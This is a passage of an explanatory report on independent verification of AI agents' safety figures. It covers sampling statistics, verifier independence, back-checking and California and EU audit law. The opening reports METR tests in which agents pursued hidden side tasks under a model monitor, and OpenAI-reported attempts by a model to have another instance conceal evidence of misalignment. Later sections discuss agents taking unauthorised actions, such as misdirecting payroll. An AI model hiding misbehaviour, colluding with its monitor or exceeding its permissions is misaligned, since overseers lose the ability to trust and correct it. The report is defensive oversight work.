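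An AI reader's strength matters too. METR had agents pursue a hidden second task alongside their assigned one while another model monitored them, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. The model best able to understand a developer's newest agent may be another model from the same developer, but using it makes the check depend on the company under examination. An AI reader may also miss the same problems the agent misses, or accept the agent's poor justifications for its actions.

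An AI reader might even cooperate with the agent. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported incidents to METR that included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. These incidents don't show that an AI reader would obey such an instruction in a log, but a verifier should test for this by planting similar instructions in logs.

A rival's model reduces the shared blind spots, but the developer may refuse to send its logs through a competitor's servers. A model with openly available weights can run on the verifier's own machines or in the developer's secure room, so nobody else sees the logs. The best of these models are some months behind the leading models, so they will probably miss more. For the office agent, a sensible compromise is to have two models from different developers read every transcript and have people examine each disagreement.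 This roughly doubles the computing bill, which is small compared with the cost of staff.

### How scarcity weakens independence

While outside checks are voluntary, a developer can do without one, so verifiers may have little leverage even when they are scarce enough to choose their clients. METR wrote that its need for strong working relationships affected the design of its risk assessment of four developers in early 2026, as well as some smaller judgements. For example, it offered companies a "silent exit" from the pilot and set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions.

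Legal duties could shift this balance. Illinois will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from January 2028, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. A developer that must hire a verifier has less power to pressure a good one by threatening to go without. But if good verifiers are still scarce by then, poorly qualified firms will have a reason to enter the market, and developers could choose the least demanding of them.

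The relying party also loses bargaining power when few other verifiers could do the work. A customer that doubts a verifier's work may find only two alternatives, one already working for the developer and the other busy for months. The customer may then accept a conflict of interest that it would reject in a larger market.

Rules against conflicts of interest also shrink the pool of reviewers. AISI's chief technology officer previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. This experience is much of what makes AISI capable, and a strict ban on former developer staff would remove it. Suppose a verifier has 12 suitable reviewers. Three recently left the developer, one is applying for a job there, and two must keep information about a competitor's unreleased model secret. Sensible independence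 rules would exclude all six, which is half the team.

A customer should ask for the names of the people who will do the work, the days each is available, and who would replace them if they left. If the verifier cannot staff the whole job with people who meet the independence rules, the customer can reduce the number of claims to be checked or extend the deadline instead of relaxing the rules.

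## Re-testing the reported figure and checking the verifier's work

A verifier with suitable staff and full access can check the office agent's reported figure of 12 in 1,200 by recomputing the rate from the raw logs, re-grading a random sample of runs, re-running the original tests, and running scenarios that the developer has never seen. Like the developer, the verifier should settle its measures and criteria before it sees any results, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

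### From the logs to new scenarios

Later steps usually cost more, but they can expose errors that the cheaper ones miss.

| Step | What it can expose | What it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute from raw logs | Arithmetic slips, duplicated or dropped runs | Misbehaviour that the grader passed |
| Re-grade a random sample | A lenient or careless grader | Faults in the harness or the scenarios |
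| Re-run the original tests | A lucky or hand-picked result, or a harness that differs from the one described | Preparation for those particular tests |
| Run fresh scenarios | A model that does well only on familiar tests | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |

For the recount, the verifier should write its own program from the contract's definitions, because rerunning the developer's program would repeat any bug in it. Verifiers on the WASH Results Programme, the British water and sanitation scheme, also recalculated what suppliers reported. Their *DFID Payment by Results Guidance Note* (e-Pact, 2020) explains that some of the measures had logic complex enough to make mistakes easy.

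Re-grading should be blind. The verifier mixes the 12 flagged runs with runs that the grader passed, and hides the developer's verdicts from the people reading the runs. If the grader missed 18 cases, a random sample of 100 of the 1,188 passed runs would have about an 80% chance of including at least one. But 100 runs are too few to estimate how many cases the grader missed. If the readers find two, the best estimate is 24 among all the passed runs, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from three to more than 80. The verifier should then read more runs before it proposes a corrected rate.

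The readers may disagree with one another, and Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. When the behaviour is rare, the percentage of all runs on which readers agree is misleading. If two readers each flag 12 of the 1,200 runs but have only six in common, they agree on 99% of all runs but on only six of the 18 that either of them flagged. In that case, the definition of an unauthorised action probably needs work.

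If the true rate is 1.0% and the agent's behaviour varies at random, a re-run of the original tests will produce between 6 and 19 unauthorised actions about 96% of the time. The verifier learns more by comparing the results scenario by scenario. If the same 12 scenarios fail again, the problem lies in particular situations, which the customer may be able to avoid. A re-run is weaker evidence against a developer that published its best result. With a true rate of 1.5%, a new set of 1,200 tests would average 18 unauthorised actions and exceed 18 only about 44% of the time.

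Fresh scenarios test whether the low rate extends beyond the developer's own set. A higher rate on them could mean either that the model learned the old tests or that the new ones are harder. The verifier can separate these explanations by running both sets on an older version of the agent that had no chance to learn the original tests. If the older version also does worse on the fresh set, the new scenarios are probably harder. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on a verifier's scenarios without its consent. They also suggest planting *canary data*, distinctive material that can later reveal whether a model has trained on the test. Neither measure helps with evaluation awareness, since a model can also recognise that a new scenario is a test.

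### How many fresh scenarios are enough

The verifier must choose a count at which it will challenge the reported 1.0%. With a lower count, it will catch more real errors but also accuse honest developers more often. A common compromise limits the chance of a false accusation to 5%.

With 300 fresh scenarios and a true rate of 1.0%, the verifier should expect three unauthorised actions. Chance alone will produce six or more about 8.3% of the time and seven or more about 3.3% of the time, so the verifier should raise the alarm at seven or more. The table gives the same calculation for larger tests.

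| Fresh scenarios | Alarm at | False alarm if the true rate is 1% | Alarm if it is 2% | Alarm if it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 | 3.3% | 39% | 80% |
| 600 | 11 | 4.2% | 65% | 97% |
| 1,200 | 19 | 3.7% | 87% | 99.9% |

With 300 scenarios, the verifier will therefore detect a true rate of 3% about four times in five, but a true rate of 2% only about two times in five. With 1,200, it will detect a true rate of 2% almost nine times in ten. At the $5 per run assumed earlier, the extra 900 runs cost $4,500. Writing the extra scenarios costs more, because at an hour each they would take one person about 113 working days.

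These thresholds treat the 1.0% as a claim about the agent's true rate. If the developer offered it only as an estimate from 1,200 runs, it has its own random error, and the verifier would need eight in 300, rather than seven, to contradict it at the 5% limit.

A re-test can fail to contradict a reported figure without confirming it. A 95% interval gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. For three unauthorised actions in 300, the interval is 0.2% to 2.9%, and for 12 in 1,200 it is 0.5% to about 1.74%. The observed rate is 1.0% in both tests, but only the larger test supports a claim that the agent's true rate is below the customer's 2% ceiling.

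The verifier should also treat narrow passes and narrow failures alike. On the WASH Results Programme, verifiers responded to a borderline failure by looking for more evidence to support a pass. This was probably fair to suppliers, who received no money until they passed, but it would be dangerous here. Suppose the agent's true rate is 2%, and a verifier that gets an alarm from 300 scenarios runs 300 more and dismisses the alarm if the second set doesn't raise one too. The chance of ending with an alarm falls from 39% to 15%. If the verifier wants more data, it should decide in advance when to collect it, and combine all the results.

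### Rare and severe harms

Some actions are so damaging that the customer cares about them even at tiny rates, such as an agent paying the whole payroll into a stranger's account. Suppose the verifier sees no such payment in 1,200 runs. The *rule of three* says that if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. It follows from asking which rate would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

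(1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, so the rate is approximately 3 ÷ *n*

Twelve hundred clean runs therefore rule out rates above about one in 400. For a customer whose agents carry out 10,000 payroll tasks a day, a rate of one in 400 would still mean 25 misdirected payments daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the verifier would need three million clean runs, which would cost $15 million at $5 each. Nobody could write three million distinct, realistic scenarios by hand.

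A verifier can estimate the rate of a rare event with fewer runs by splitting the event into stages. It might find that the agent enters the payment system without permission in one run in 100. It could then start several hundred runs from that point and find that the agent sends money in one of every 100. Multiplying the two rates suggests an overall rate of about one in 10,000, which would take tens of thousands of runs to measure directly. The estimate is reliable only if an agent placed inside the payment system behaves like one that got there on its own, and it covers only the route to harm that the verifier thought of. For catastrophic harms, a low count should therefore carry less weight than safeguards that block the behaviour and determined attempts to provoke it.

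### Why 1,200 scenarios may be worth only 250

All these calculations assume that the scenarios are independent, but developers often produce large test sets by writing a few templates and varying the details. One template might leave a password file in a shared folder, and its variants might change only the department and the file name. An agent that takes the password in one variant will probably take it in others, so the twentieth variant adds little information.

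Statisticians measure this overlap with the *design effect*, the factor by which related cases shrink a sample:

design effect = 1 + (variants per template − 1) × correlation

The correlation runs from 0, when results within a template are unrelated, to 1, when they are always identical. If the 1,200 scenarios come from 60 templates with 20 variants each, and the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The set carries about as much information as 250 independent scenarios. The upper end of the interval around 1.0% rises from 1.74% to about 3.2%, well above the customer's ceiling. With a correlation of 1, the set would carry only as much information as 60 independent scenarios.

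Running each of 240 scenarios five times creates the same problem. The verifier should ask how many templates the developer used and calculate the interval from differences between them. It should also spread its fresh scenarios over as many templates as it can. In this example, 300 unrelated scenarios would be more informative than the developer's 1,200.

### Looking hardest where errors are likely

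A verifier with limited time can test more heavily where it expects problems. Health programmes call this *risk-based sampling*, and the evidence for it is encouraging but thin. *Increasing the Use of Verification Results within Performance-Based Financing Programs* (Gorman, 2024) cites a maternal and child health programme in Zimbabwe that cut its verification costs by 47% this way. The WASH Results Programme also concentrated its checks on high risks, and its monitoring and verification cost about 3.6% of the implementation budget. That figure comes from the original contracts, so it may leave out what suppliers spent on improving their own data.

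It is hard to know where the risks are. In the Zimbabwean male circumcision programme whose patient interviews revealed so many doubtful records, Gorman found that each additional staff member at a site was associated with 73% higher odds that the site had reported more procedures than its files supported. Each additional ten kilometres from the main clinic was associated with 29% lower odds. Gorman had expected sites with more staff to keep better records, and suspects that both patterns reflect how busy the sites were, but the data could not confirm this. A verifier with the same expectation would have concentrated on sites with fewer staff, where over-reporting was less likely.

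Cheap checks of clinic files were no better as a guide. The files supported 94% of the 36,877 procedures that verifiers reviewed, but sites that did well in the file check were no more likely to do well in the patient interviews. The two checks agreed on whether a site was over-reporting in only 43% of cases. The interviews were an imperfect standard because interviewers failed to reach many patients. Even so, a verifier of AI figures should not skip testing fresh scenarios just because a developer's logs support its figures.

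Risk-based sampling can also inflate the raw rate of unauthorised actions. Suppose 120 of the developer's 1,200 scenarios involve passwords and account for seven of the 12 unauthorised actions, while the other 1,080 account for five. A verifier that divides 300 fresh scenarios equally between the two groups should expect nine or ten unauthorised actions, a rate of about 3.1%, even if the agent behaves exactly as reported. To recover the reported 1.0%, it must weight each group's rate by that group's share of the original set. It should also choose some scenarios purely at random to find risks it did not expect.

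### What would deter a false report

Someone has to check the verifier's work, because verifiers can cheat too. In Burkina Faso, a health scheme paid its interviewers only for patients whose answers matched the clinic's data. Research that Gorman cites found that the interviewers falsified data in most cases, using deliberate and organised methods.

Suppose a verifier could keep $5 million of future work by approving a figure it knows to be false. A second organisation back-checks 20% of the verifier's reports and detects a false one 80% of the time, so the chance of exposure is 0.20 × 0.80, or 16%. If the verifier cares only about money, it will report honestly when:

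chance of a back-check × chance of detection × loss if exposed > gain from pleasing the client

The loss must therefore exceed $5 million ÷ 0.16, or $31.25 million. If exposed, the verifier would presumably also lose the $5 million of future work, so other penalties would have to total more than $26.25 million. Forfeiting a $200,000 fee would hardly matter, because a 16% chance of losing it amounts to an average loss of $32,000.

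Small changes in the terms have large effects on the loss required:

| Terms | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|
| As above | $31.25 million |
| Back-checks on every report | $6.25 million |
| Detection falls from 80% to 39% | $63.5 million |
| Gain from pleasing the client falls to $100,000 | $625,000 |

The two detection rates are for a back-check with 300 fresh scenarios when the verifier has approved a figure of 1.0% and the true rate is 3% or 2%. A small falsehood is therefore harder to deter than a large one, although it may also gain the verifier less. The $100,000 is the average loss of next year's fees in the earlier example of a verifier paid a flat fee. Few AI verifiers could pay $31 million, so the most practical remedy is probably to reduce what a verifier gains by approving a false figure. Assigning the next contract by lot would make that gain much smaller.

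Buyers can also back-check individual findings instead of whole reports. In Gujarat, a fifth of each auditor's readings were subject to re-measurement, so an auditor who invented many readings ran a high risk of being caught. If an AI verifier falsifies five findings and each has an independent 16% chance of being caught, the back-checker will catch at least one about 58% of the time.

Heavy penalties require stronger evidence than a different count, because a back-check with 300 scenarios would contradict an honest and correct figure of 1.0% about 3.3% of the time. The buyer should treat such a contradiction as a reason to inspect the verifier's files. Transcripts showing that the verifier ignored clear violations would be much stronger evidence of dishonesty or negligence.

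### What inspection did for financial auditors

In the United States, a permanent body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), checks the work of financial auditors. It inspects firms every year if they audit at least 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors re-examine selected audits and publish how often the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

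The best evidence that inspection improves audits comes from foreign auditors, because some governments barred the American inspectors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors that were open to inspection with those that were not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and they let clients manipulate their earnings less. The two groups did not observably differ before inspections began, and the improvement also appeared in countries that already had an audit regulator. Governments did not grant access at random, so other differences between the countries may have contributed, but the similar starting point makes inspection a plausible cause.

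Inspecting an auditor may also improve audits that the inspectors did not review. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that used PCAOB-registered auditors but were not listed in the United States. The quality of their audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection.

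*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) likewise finds evidence that inspections improved audits by prompting audit firms to fix their faults. It also identifies an obstacle that would affect AI verifiers. Stricter auditing can raise fees and produce more unfavourable opinions, and both make a client more likely to dismiss its auditor.

#### A sudden fall in reported faults

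The inspectors' latest results also show how hard it is to judge a back-checker from its findings. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the share of inspected audits with inadequate evidence at the four largest accounting firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% over the same period, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

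CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) doubts that better auditing explains all of the improvement. It puts the odds that the final year's fall was due to chance at one in 14,000. During the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its staff and budget. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and the four firms' final reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post suggests that some challenges succeeded, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

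Other results do not settle the matter. CPAB (2026), Canada's audit inspector, found significant problems in 34% of files in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, so Canadian auditors also improved, but without the sudden drop in the last year. Two smaller American firms improved too, but still had rates of 33% and 34%. Inspectors choose most audits by risk, so a change in how they choose them could also affect the rate. A combination of real improvement and more lenient inspection seems more likely than either alone, but nobody outside can confirm it.

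According to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026), the two American regulators began 39 actions against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than in 2024, and total fines fell 66% to $17.9 million. The average was about $460,000 per action, which is far too little on its own to deter a firm with $5 million at stake.

An AI back-checker could make its own record easier to judge by inserting a few reports with known errors among those it inspects and publishing how many its staff catch. It could also publish how many draft findings it withdrew after a verifier objected. The blog suggests that companies ask their auditors for similar information, including any findings that were in the draft inspection report but not the final one.

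### Who could back-check AI verifiers

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could inspect verifiers, fine them and withdraw their accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. One of its methods would be *re-performance*, in which a second auditor with equal access repeats an audit. To limit capture, much of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint members.

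Such a body could start small. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million (SEC, 2026), more than 36 times what the American government's AI testing centre receives. But PCAOB inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the four largest accounting firms in 2025, while an AI verifier may complete only a handful of large jobs a year. The new body could examine every job, which would reduce the penalty needed to keep verifiers honest.

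Until that body exists, a buyer has several imperfect choices. Another AI verifier has the right skills, but if there are only three in the market, each will expect the others to check its work later and may go easy on them. Government institutes have expertise but also have their own priorities. University researchers are a larger pool, and Gujarat relied on engineering colleges for its back-checks. For the office agent, a university team could re-grade transcripts and run new scenarios if its members had no recent ties to the developer or the verifier. The customer's staff could also read a few dozen transcripts, since they know best which payroll actions need permission.

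A back-checker can repeat the work only if the first verifier kept good records. Brundage and colleagues want the records to cover the procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning behind key judgements. The developer must also keep the tested model and harness available. New models arrive every month or two, so a back-checker that waits more than a few weeks may find that the original version is no longer available.

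### When two competent teams get different figures

Suppose the verifier confirms 12 in 1,200, or 1.0%, but a back-checker finds nine in 300, or 3.0%. Neither team has necessarily made a mistake, and they should first check whether chance could explain the gap. If the agent's rate were the same in both tests, the back-checker would get a result at least this high less than 2% of the time, so the tests probably differ in some way. If the back-checker had found five in 300, or 1.7%, chance would produce a result at least that high about a quarter of the time, so the teams would have little reason to look for another cause.

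The teams should next exchange a sample of transcripts and grade them blind. If their verdicts match, they can run each other's scenarios in each other's harnesses, which might give these rates:

| | Verifier's harness | Back-checker's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scenarios | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Back-checker's scenarios | 1.1% | 3.0% |

In this example, the rate depends on the harness and hardly on the scenarios. Perhaps the verifier's harness reminds the agent of its permissions and the back-checker's does not. The customer should use the figure from the harness closest to its own. Averaging the two figures would give about 2%, which neither harness produces.

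Sometimes the cause will remain unclear, or the teams will disagree about whether an action needed permission. On the WASH Results Programme, the British government commissioned the work and made the final decision when verifiers and suppliers could not agree on a method. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes between an auditor and the company. The office agent's customer could settle what its own permissions mean, but an outside arbitrator should decide technical disputes, because the customer's managers may want the purchase to go ahead. Until the dispute is resolved, the customer should plan for the 3.0% and keep the agent away from payroll.

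## Legal rules for AI verifiers

No American law yet requires the developer of the office agent to have its 1.0% figure checked. California has gone furthest in regulating AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules for auditors but do not require developers to hire one. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

| Status | Rule | Main effect on outside checks |
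|---|---|---|
| In force | California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and describe how they use outside evaluators |
| In force | The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Developers that sign the code bring in outside evaluators for the riskiest models |
| From 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents |
| By 1 May 2027 | SB 813 | California publishes criteria for approved verifiers |
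| By 1 December 2027 | AB 1405 | California opens a register of AI auditors |
| From January 2028 | Illinois's audit duty | The largest developers commission independent audits |
| From 1 January 2029 | AB 1405 | Only registered auditors may carry out certain audits |
| Proposed | California's November 2026 recommendations | Developers undergo verification by licensed organisations |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models. A developer that invented a figure for how often its model helps with biological weapons could therefore face a penalty. The 1.0% figure for the office agent concerns ordinary commercial harm, so SB 53 probably does not cover it.

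### Which checks the California laws cover

The central term in both new laws is *covered AI audit*, which the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer followed the safety framework it published under SB 53 would probably qualify. Recounting the 12 in 1,200 for one customer probably would not, because the 2% ceiling comes from a contract. The answer is less clear if the developer includes the 1.0% in a report that SB 53 requires and the verifier examines the logging and grading behind it.

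The duties that AB 1405 places on auditors' work apply only to covered audits. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor must supply its certifications, the laws it audits under and a standard operating procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The state publishes this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors don't have to pass a test to register, so registration shows buyers only that an auditor has submitted the required information.

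SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the register. California's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as *independent verification organisations* (IVOs) after considering their expertise, staff, conflicts of interest and independence. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Each IVO reports every year on its methods and any funding change that bears on its independence. It may redact secrets from these reports if it explains why.

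### Fees, staff and penalties

SB 813 allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but no payment may depend on the result. An IVO could charge a flat $200,000 to check the office agent, but not $150,000 plus another $50,000 for confirming the 1.0%. The rule does not address the incentive to please the company in the hope of winning next year's contract.

The same rule could obstruct accuracy bonuses like those in Gujarat. Such a bonus rewards a correct finding whether or not it suits the developer, but under a strict reading it could count as a payment that depends on results. The bonus is less likely to break the rule if the customer pays it. SB 813 also leaves open whether free computing counts as payment. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding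 who may verify AI* (2026).

AB 1405 sets more direct rules for individual auditors. People working on a covered audit may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company until their part in the audit is over. The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for that company in a role with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. If METR's assessment of Anthropic had been a covered audit, the evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the team. The law would still allow someone to audit a developer's safety team 13 months after leaving it, or to join the developer the day after finishing their work on the audit.

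A broader clause bars any financial, business or employment interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's independence, but it gives no percentages. Anthropic employees supplied 32% of Transluce's income in 2025, and the text leaves unclear whether that would disqualify Transluce from a covered audit of Anthropic. Licensed accountants satisfy all these independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, so the 12-month bar may not apply to them in the same form.

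Enforcement depends on complaints. The agency may investigate when someone reports a violation, but AB 1405 provides for no routine inspections and sets no fines. After giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the violation, the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Removal would end the auditor's covered work in California, which could be a large loss. But if complaints exposed only one false report in 50, an auditor that stood to gain $5 million from a false report would be deterred only by a loss of more than $250 million, by the arithmetic used earlier for back-checks. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to complain, and AB 1405 forbids auditors from silencing or punishing them for it.

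### What the auditor must report, and to whom

A covered audit must end in a signed report that sets out:

- its scope, objectives and results, with the evidence for them;
- measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, so far as the audit covers them;
- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access.

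The last item is the most useful to a relying party. If the developer of the office agent withheld the logs of 100 runs, an auditor bound by AB 1405 would have to disclose that in the report. Auditors must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, which would also help a back-checker.

However, the auditor owes this report only to the company it audited. Neither law gives the customer or the public a right to read it, or gives the auditor any right of access. AB 1405 requires a team to collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, but sets no minimum number of people or days. Two competent reviewers could comply in a week if they listed everything they had no time to assess.

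### An audit as evidence in a lawsuit

Under SB 813, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

If the office agent paid a month's wages into a stranger's account and the customer sued for negligence, the developer could cite its audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. The customer could answer that the auditor tested a different harness or had warned of this weakness. The court would weigh both arguments, and the audit would not give the developer immunity. SB 813 also does not make a developer liable merely because it failed to meet a standard set under the law.

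A law firm's guide on Mondaq says the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That is plausible, but the wording doesn't stop claimants from using an audit too, and a report listing deficiencies the developer never fixed could be their best evidence. This risk may lead some developers to commission a narrower audit, or none.

The clause is also nearly useless for now, because it covers only audits performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", and the agency has not yet published any standards. A developer that finishes an audit this winter could still offer it as evidence under ordinary rules, but cannot count on help from SB 813.

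### What the amendments removed

SB 813 originally offered developers much stronger legal protection. The 2025 bill would have let private organisations certify AI systems and created a legal presumption that could protect the developers of certified models, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By January 2026, the bill would also have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The bill's sponsor was Fathom, which promotes independent verification. A later California Assembly committee analysis describes two sets of standards that the commission would have published, one for meeting the legal minimum and another for systems that substantially exceeded it.

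The final law has no commission, no certificates and no presumption. The Senate passed the January version 31 to 7 and the final one 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The narrower bill was evidently easier to support, although the summer's break-ins may also have changed some votes.

These cuts helped relying parties in one respect, because a certificate that protected its holder in court would have been very valuable, giving developers a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier. But without the commission, California has no body specifically responsible for deciding how safe a model should be. The agency will set criteria for choosing verifiers, and the verifiers will largely use their own measures.

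AB 1405 lost a rule that was more important for independence, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the version that included it. Earlier drafts also restricted what auditors could disclose about their clients and would have started registration in January 2027. The final law has no general confidentiality rule, so the parties must write their own. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in 2025 to meet opponents' concerns, as another California Assembly analysis explains.

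### The governor's faster timetable

The two laws gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its IVO criteria and until 1 January 2029 to open the register. On 18 September 2026, Newsom brought both deadlines forward in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The criteria are now due by 1 May 2027 and the register by 1 December 2027. Summaries of the order conflict on the register date, and the guide on Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December, but the order itself sets 1 December.

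The order does not mention the ban on unregistered audits, which still begins on 1 January 2029, so auditors will be able to register voluntarily for the 13 months before then. AB 1405 places its duties on "registered" auditors, so an auditor that registers early apparently takes on those duties early, and a buyer could reasonably prefer one that does. Buyers cannot count on the faster dates when planning, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the state and the agency still has to consider applications after it publishes the criteria.

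### The November 2026 recommendations

The order also directed the agency to consult national experts on stronger rules, including whether large developers should have to host IVOs inside their offices. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, drew on advice from four outside experts, and Newsom released it on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

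UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the report asks the state to consider assigning evaluations itself, and to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

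These proposals would remove much of the developer's leverage. A developer would have to have a verifier, and could not pick a lenient one because the state would assign it. With unredacted findings, at least one relying party, the state, could judge whether a redaction hid something important. Staff may be reluctant to speak candidly to verifiers after the dismissals at OpenAI, and wider whistleblower protection might make them more willing.

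The recommendations are weakest on capacity. They would create a great deal of compulsory work for organisations that already struggle to keep up with new models, and licensing could further reduce the number of verifiers. The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, which would make each additional day of checking more expensive. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster whose purposes include safety testing, so verifiers might recover some of it as computing time.

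None of this is law, and any bill could change as much as SB 813 did. The Legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Europe, New York and Washington

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside testing today. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, and to reduce the risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

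A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own tests. The code exempts a model that is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process. It also exempts a developer that has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed. That developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption is realistic, but it lets the shortage of verifiers excuse developers from outside testing.

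The code has stronger rules on access than California's laws do. Signatories promise evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test data without permission. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. According to The Next Web, Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

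However, the code calls for evaluation rather than verification, so it is of little use to a customer who wants someone to recount the developer's own figure. The code may not cover the office agent at all, since it addresses only the most capable models and the most serious risks.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. As enacted, the RAISE Act requires published safety frameworks and incident reports but no outside audit. The Carnegie report says that under SB 53, companies disclose their evidence and government bodies verify it, and it concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. New York will face the same problem, because a published framework is useful to a relying party only if someone competent checks whether the company follows it.

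Federal law imposes no equivalent duty. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

### What each rule leaves to the contract

| Rule | Independence | Access | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No rules for verifiers | No right of access | No requirement |
| AB 1405, for covered audits | Bars some staff and conflicts of interest | The report must list gaps | The team must be competent, with no minimum time |
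| SB 813, for IVOs | Bars fees that depend on results | No right of access | The state considers expertise and staff |
| EU code, for signatories | Evaluators must be independent | Adequate access, information and time | Developers may go without if they find no one qualified |
| November 2026 recommendations | Licensing, and possibly state assignment | Sufficient access, with full findings for the state | Licensing tests expertise but adds to demand |

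California's enacted rules are most useful on independence. A customer can use their wording even if its own check is not an audit the rules cover. The customer could also restore a provision that legislators removed, a 12-month ban on joining the developer. The EU code is the better model for access. No rule in the table gives a private customer the right to read the verifier's findings or requires anyone to repeat a sample of the verifier's measurements. A customer that wants either must get the developer and the verifier to agree to it before the work begins.

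## Writing the verification contract

A customer that wants to read the verifier's findings or have a second organisation repeat part of the work has to secure those rights in the contract. It should first decide what will depend on the result, because the stakes determine how hard the developer will push for a good figure.

### Money, market access and legal protection

A customer can withhold part of the price until a verifier confirms a safety figure, or refuse to buy an unverified product. Legislatures can add legal protection. California lets a developer cite an audit in court. In May 2026 Connecticut passed a pilot scheme under which verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

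Paul Clist, an economist who studies payment by results in foreign aid, argues that strong incentives suit measures that are hard to improve without improving the outcome itself. A household survey of vaccinated children nearly meets this condition, since the easiest way to raise the figure is to vaccinate more children. A nurse can raise the total on a clinic's tally sheet by recording vaccinations that were never given, so that measure doesn't meet the condition.

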